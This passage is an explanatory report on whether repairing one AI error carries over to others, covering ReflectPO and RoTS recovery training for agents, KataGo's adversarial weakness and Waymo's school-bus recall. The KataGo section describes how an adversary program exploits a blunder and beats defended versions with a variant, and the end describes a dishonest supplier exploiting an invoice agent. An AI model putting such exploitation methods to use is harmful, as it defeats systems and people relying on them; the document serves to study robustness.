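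A test with an invented rule would also distinguish the rival account, that stronger models have only seen more cases, from the others. If that account is right, stronger models should need as many examples of the rule as weaker ones. The big gains on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games are evidence against this, but only if the developers had not trained their models on similar games.

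## Does fixing one kind of error help with others?

Training an agent to recover from errors can improve its results on new tasks and across several kinds of error at once. But the two most detailed studies trained agents on a wide mix of errors, and neither left one kind out of training to test whether practice on the others would help with it. Less encouragingly, two specialised AI systems, a Go program and a driverless taxi, each kept failing in much the same way after their developers tried to fix a known fault.

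### How ReflectPO trains an agent to recover

Reinforcement learning can strengthen recovery only if the agent sometimes recovers, and small models rarely do. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on two benchmarks before training it. In BFCL-v3 Multi-Turn, agents call software functions over several rounds of requests. In τ²-Bench, they serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, labeled the errors and repairs.

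| | BFCL-v3 | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 79.4% | 96.0% |
| Steps that were wrong | 16.3% | 28.7% |
| Wrong steps the agent later corrected | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Runs with errors in which it corrected all of them | 18.0% | 3.4% |

ReflectPO gives the model more recoveries to learn from. For each training task, it works as follows:

1. The agent makes eight ordinary attempts at the task.
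2. The system looks for places where attempts that began identically went different ways and got different results. It also looks for loops, in which an agent repeats the same actions and gets the same responses.
3. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writes a hint. Where attempts diverged, it compares the worst one with another that did at least as well. For a loop, it suggests something else to try.
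4. The system restores a saved state from the poor attempt, adds the hint, and lets the agent continue to the end.
5. Training makes the agent's new actions more likely if they led to a better result than the original attempt, and less likely if they led to a worse one.

Rollback would normally return the agent to a point before its error, but ReflectPO usually restarts it after the error, so the agent has to deal with the consequences. For example, the invoice agent might fail in five of its eight attempts because it queues a payment without checking the supplier's statement. The guide model could compare one of these failures with a successful attempt and suggest checking the statement. The agent would then resume the failed attempt with the wrong entry still in the ledger.

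The strength of the training signal depends on the rewards, $r$, at the end of the two attempts:

$$A = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r_{\text{recovery}} - r_{\text{original}}}{\sigma},\ -1,\ 1\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how much the outcomes of different choices vary across the current batch of training tasks, and "clip" keeps the result between −1 and 1. If both attempts fail with the same reward, $A$ is zero and the agent learns nothing from the recovery attempt. Li and Cai don't ask the guide model to make sure its hints are right, but the comparison produces a negative signal when a hint makes the result worse.

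The system removes the hint from the context when it updates the model, so the model learns to take the same actions without it. Alakuijala and colleagues' coaching method has the same aim, but people wrote its hints.

### Did the training help on new tasks?

Li and Cai trained two sizes of Qwen3 on 2,457 tasks from EnvScaler, a separate collection of artificial tool environments, and tested them on BFCL-v3 and τ²-Bench. They compared ReflectPO with Reinforce++, the ordinary reinforcement learning method it builds on, and with Fission-GRPO, another method that turns failed attempts into practice at correcting errors.

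| Training | BFCL-v3, 4 billion | τ²-Bench, 4 billion | BFCL-v3, 8 billion | τ²-Bench, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 31.3% | 41.8% | 33.6% |
| Reinforce++ | 36.5% | 31.1% | 43.5% | 35.1% |
| Fission-GRPO | 33.8% | 26.8% | 45.4% | 32.1% |
| ReflectPO | 36.9% | 36.0% | 48.1% | 37.4% |

ReflectPO did best in all four columns, so what the models learned was useful outside the training tasks. But practice at recovery doesn't always carry over, since Fission-GRPO left both models worse at τ²-Bench than they were without training. ReflectPO's gains were uneven. On the phone company's tasks, the smaller model's score rose from 14.4% to 26.3%, while the larger one's stayed at about 25%. Li and Cai set up the training conversations to resemble τ²-Bench, so familiarity with the format may account for some of the improvement.

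On the larger model, the recovery attempts produced about half of ReflectPO's advantage over Reinforce++. The average score was 41.3% with Reinforce++, 45.4% with ReflectPO, and 43.2% with a version that used ReflectPO's way of crediting individual actions but no recovery attempts.

Recovery improved only a little. Reinforce++ reduced the number of errors but hardly changed the share that the agent corrected. ReflectPO reduced errors further and raised that share by 2.5 percentage points over Reinforce++, which would still leave nearly four out of five errors uncorrected. This small gain may understate the progress, because the errors that remain may be harder to correct.

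Li and Cai sorted errors on BFCL-v3 into five broad groups, including acting without checking a file's state, ignoring a requirement, and misreading a search result. ReflectPO corrected a larger share of errors than the untrained model in all five groups, and a larger share than Reinforce++ in four.

Rereading its own steps could help an agent recover from errors in all of these groups. In one run, a user wanted a spending limit equivalent to 20,000 Chinese yuan. The agent converted the amount to $2,857.14 but set the limit to 20,000. It then reread its previous step, noticed that it had used the wrong currency, and corrected the limit. An agent could also catch a missed requirement or a misread search result this way. But the training tasks may have included errors from all five groups, so the results don't show that practice on one group helped with another.

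### Practice for agents that use a screen

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, tested recovery by giving every agent the same mistakes. They collected failed desktop runs from 12 agents. Experts identified the action that caused each failure and corrected any unrelated mistakes before it. The resulting test, GUI-RobustEval, replays each run past the error, and then the agent under test takes over with the earlier steps in its context. The test has 1,216 cases covering 11 kinds of error.

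| Agent | Recognised the error on taking over | Success, one step after the error | Success, five steps after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.9% | 16.5% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.1 with Jedi-7B | 34.6% | 44.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4% | 46.1% | 33.5% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3% | 37.2% | 25.9% |
| RoTS-7B | 51.9% | 36.6% | 26.7% |
| RoTS-32B | 58.8% | 41.8% | 33.2% |

Every agent did worse when it took over later. By then, more had gone wrong on the screen, and the record contained more steps based on the mistake.

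GPT-5.1 recognised about a third of the errors with or without Jedi-7B, a smaller model that turns its plans into clicks. But it succeeded more than twice as often with Jedi-7B, which suggests that much of its difficulty was in carrying out repairs.

Agents recovered from slips more often than from misunderstandings. Averaged over five leading agents, the success rate was 45.4% after a typing error and 43.1% after a click on the wrong button, but only 16.7% after the agent misunderstood the task and 12.7% after it worked on the wrong file or part of a document.

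The two RoTS agents in the table are Qwen2.5-VL models that Bu and colleagues fine-tuned on synthetic runs. To produce these, they had three other agents attempt 20,000 practice tasks. Each agent started with four runs per task, which the system then extended in 32 rounds. When a run succeeded, the system restarted it from a step where the agent was likely to go wrong, which exposed new errors. When a run failed, a model found the error and wrote advice based on other runs of the task. An agent then continued from the error with this advice.

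To choose where to restart a successful run, the system gave each step a fragility score:

$$f = (1-r) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(V_{\text{before}}+1)}{V+1}}$$

The first part is high when a checking model approves only a small share, $r$, of the agent's proposed next actions. The second part favours steps the system has rarely restarted from. $V$ counts restarts from this step, $V_{\text{before}}$ counts restarts from the one before it, and $c$ sets the weight given to variety.

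This method uses a lot of data. It produced 68 runs per task for each of the three agents, or about 4 million runs in all, and cost roughly $48,000. Bu and colleagues kept 800,000 steps for training, including 80,000 in which the agent recognised and corrected an error.

The training carried over to new tasks. RoTS-32B completed 47.4% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, up from 3.9% before fine-tuning, and none of these were among the practice tasks. Much of that gain must come from learning to operate a computer, since nine tenths of the training steps did not involve recovering from an error.

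RoTS-32B also outscored the average of the five leading agents on all 11 kinds of error, by 6.3 to 11.3 points. This comparison with other models doesn't measure how much the training improved recovery from each kind. The averages include cases with an error depth of zero, which the paper describes in one place as starting just after the error and in another as starting before it.

### Does it matter whose mistakes the agent practises on?

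Training agents to recover from people's mistakes did little to help them recover from their own. Bu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four sets of 100,000 steps. In three of the sets, 10,000 of the steps were recoveries.

| Ordinary steps from | Recoveries from | Recognised the error | Completed the task after an error | Success on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | None | 15.6% | 10.4% | 15.3% |
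| People | People | 17.2% | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| People | Agents | 26.6% | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| Agents | Agents | 32.1% | 22.1% | 21.4% |

When the ordinary steps came from people, adding human recoveries raised success after an error by 1.1 points, while adding agents' recoveries raised it by 9.1 points. Bu and colleagues attribute the difference to the mistakes in the human data often being slips that are obvious immediately, while agents also make planning errors that become apparent several steps later. The two sets of recoveries may also differ in other ways, such as how clearly they explain the correction.

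A second experiment suggests that training on short recoveries helps only partly with long ones. Without recoveries in its training data, the model completed 12.1% of tasks after an error. Adding recoveries that finished the task in at most two steps raised this to 15.5%. With recoveries of up to five steps, it reached 20.7%, and with no limit, 22.1%. The total amount of training data was the same throughout. The shortest recoveries alone therefore gave about a third of the gain from recoveries of any length.

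Too much recovery practice creates new errors. The model did best on OSWorld when recoveries made up 10% of its training steps. At 30%, its success rate fell to 14.8%, lower than with no recoveries. A RoTS agent was looking for shirts on a shopping site when a page failed to load completely. It mistook this for the wrong page and went back twice, although it could have continued from there. Similarly, an invoice agent trained on too many missed minus signs might start reversing correct entries. A developer who fixes credit notes should therefore also retest ordinary invoices.

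Researchers could use GUI-RobustEval to test whether learning to recover from some kinds of error helps with others. They could train one model on 10 of its 11 kinds of error and another on all 11, then compare how well the two recover from the omitted kind. This would be more informative than Duan and colleagues' finding that, within single runs, agents repaired later errors more often if they were of the same type as an earlier one. That pattern could arise because some types are easier to repair.

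### A weakness in Go that survived its repairs

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go better than any person. It is not a language-model agent, but there is an unusually clear record of attempts to repair one of its weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, called an adversary, to exploit KataGo's mistakes. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

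The adversary beats KataGo by leading it into serious blunders, although the adversary doesn't play Go well itself. In the best-known version of the attack, KataGo builds a ring of stones and treats it as safe while the adversary surrounds it. The same adversary also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use its strategy.

Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained on games of this kind to resist the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) examined three defences, one of which replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type. One defended version withstood the original attack, but the adversary beat it with a slight variant of its old strategy after further training, which took only 8% of the computing power used for the defence.

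Go should be a favourable case for such a repair. The rules never change, every game has a clear result, and KataGo is far stronger than people in ordinary play. Resisting attacks also doesn't have to conflict with playing well against normal opponents, as it can in other fields.

But an opponent also makes an incomplete repair look worse than it would in ordinary use. Suppose a weakness has 100 equally rare variants and the developers fix 99 of them. If the variants turn up by chance, failures from this weakness fall by 99%. An opponent who discovers the last variant can use it in every game, so the program still loses nearly every time.

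### Waymo and the school buses

In the autumn of 2025, some of the driverless taxis run by Alphabet's company Waymo stopped for school buses as the law requires, then drove on while the buses still had their red lights flashing or their stop arms out. No opponent was looking for weaknesses in the cars, which use a specialised driving system rather than a language-model agent.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October after a media report about one of these cars, according to Michigan Public (2025). Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which most cars received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars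 then calculated that they were blocking a stopped school bus and drove on.

Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles so that they prioritized staying still for a school bus over getting out of its way. It filed a recall in December. By then, it had linked the fault to 12 citations, the last on 14 November, and to no collisions.

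In December, The Washington Times (2025) reported that school officials in Austin, Texas, had pointed to at least three more violations since Waymo completed the fix. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, and gives a total of 24 for the school year. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes the video from 19 December, in which a car slows but doesn't fully stop as an adult and a child cross in front of it.

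The incident on 12 January had a different immediate cause from the one Waymo had repaired. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

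So the November fix may have worked as intended and still not prevented this violation. Such incidents also seem to have other causes. If Waymo's engineers noticed a rise in them after the August release, some probably happened before it.

The Austin figures don't make clear whether the fix reduced violations. At least six of the 24 violations came in the eight weeks after 17 November, and at most 18 came in the roughly three months before that. The later period included the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays, when fewer school buses were running. Waymo told local media it had seen "material improvement" since the update.

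A fair comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers would use violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. An Austin police official compared the cars unfavourably with human drivers because about 98% of the humans did not receive a second citation in the autumn term. But one person encounters few school buses, while the same Waymo software drives thousands of cars.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion.

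The fix may have had an effect even though most incidents came after it. The fault had been widespread for only about two months before the fix, and almost a year has passed since. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the following 12, 60% would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate fell from 10 to 2.5. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs the number of encounters with stopped buses in each period as well as the number of violations.

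### How many clean trials show that a rare failure is gone?

Waymo's record since March raises a general problem. A period without failures is good news, but how much it proves depends on how many chances to fail it contained. If a failure has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

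$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works well once $n$ is about 30 or more. The last column below applies it to credit notes, which make up one in 1,000 of the company's documents.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Documents needed to get that many credit notes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 30,000 |
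| 300 | 1% | 300,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 30 million |

To show that a failure occurs less than once in 10,000 trials, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 47,000 in total, because the upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ trials becomes roughly $4.7/n$.

Even a good fix can fail such a test. If the true error rate is one in 20,000, half the permitted rate, the chance of 30,000 trials without an error is only $e^{-1.5}$, or 22%. It takes far fewer trials to show that a fix has helped. If the agent used to get 10% of credit notes wrong, about 30 without an error are enough to show that it has improved.

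The bound on Waymo's failure rate depends on how many stopped school buses its cars have encountered since March. The bound would be 1% after 300 encounters without a violation and 0.03% after 10,000. But having no citations is weaker evidence than having no violations, since the first known case in 2025 led to no citation. If only one violation in three leads to a citation, the bound is three times as high.

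The trials must also be independent and resemble the cases the system will meet. For example, testing a car on 30,000 simulated buses would not measure how often a human assistant gives the car the wrong answer.

A clean record also applies only to the system as it was during the trials. Waymo's fault appeared when an update to the cars' predictions interacted with existing features. Switching an agent to a newer model could undo an earlier fix in the same way, so the company needs to repeat at least some of its tests.

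### What might make a repair spread?

Four differences between these cases may help explain how far their repairs carried over.

| Case | Do the errors share a cause? | Feedback | Relevant prior knowledge | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReflectPO | Possibly, a failure to check earlier steps | A reward for each attempt | Broad | No |
| Screen-using agents | Partly, as people's and agents' errors differ | Other models judge runs and steps | Broad | No |
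| KataGo | Largely, since a variant of the old trick still worked | A win or a loss | Go only | Yes |
| Waymo | No, there were at least two causes | Bus cameras and citations, after the event | Driving | No |

Fixing the cause of one error should also fix other errors with the same cause, even if they look different. If the invoice agent drops minus signs whenever it reads a number, correcting this will also help with refunds and reversed bank charges. If it reads the sign correctly but assumes that every document from a supplier is an invoice, correcting how it reads minus signs won't help. After fixing errors on credit notes, a developer could check whether the fix also works for reversed bank charges by testing the agent on them before giving it any examples.

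Training an agent on some errors doesn't necessarily fix others with the same cause. The defended version of KataGo learned to handle the original attack but kept the underlying weakness. Similarly, an agent fine-tuned on five credit notes may learn what those five look like instead of what a negative total means.

Clear feedback isn't enough either, since KataGo had the clearest feedback of all. But this kind of training can't start without it. ReflectPO needs a reward that separates better attempts from worse ones, and Waymo's cars got no immediate signal that they had broken the law. For a rare case, someone may have to check each result by hand.

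Prior knowledge may give language models an advantage. Qwen3-8B could correct the spending limit because it had already learned that yuan and dollars are different currencies. KataGo processes only Go positions, so nobody can explain the trick to it in words. A language-model agent's other abilities could therefore help it apply a correction more widely, but neither study of recovery training tested this by varying the model's prior knowledge. In ReflectPO, some of the useful knowledge may also have come from the stronger model that wrote the hints.

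With ReflectPO, average scores rose by 5.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.4 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, but the smaller model gained more on τ²-Bench. With results for only two sizes, it's unclear whether recovery training transfers better in stronger models.

A developer can conclude less from testing when an opponent chooses the future cases, because the $3/n$ bound holds only if those cases arise in the same way as the test cases. Most suppliers aren't trying to fool the invoice agent, but a dishonest one who finds a type of credit note that the agent pays as an invoice can keep sending that type. The agent could handle 30,000 ordinary credit notes without error in testing and still have this weakness.
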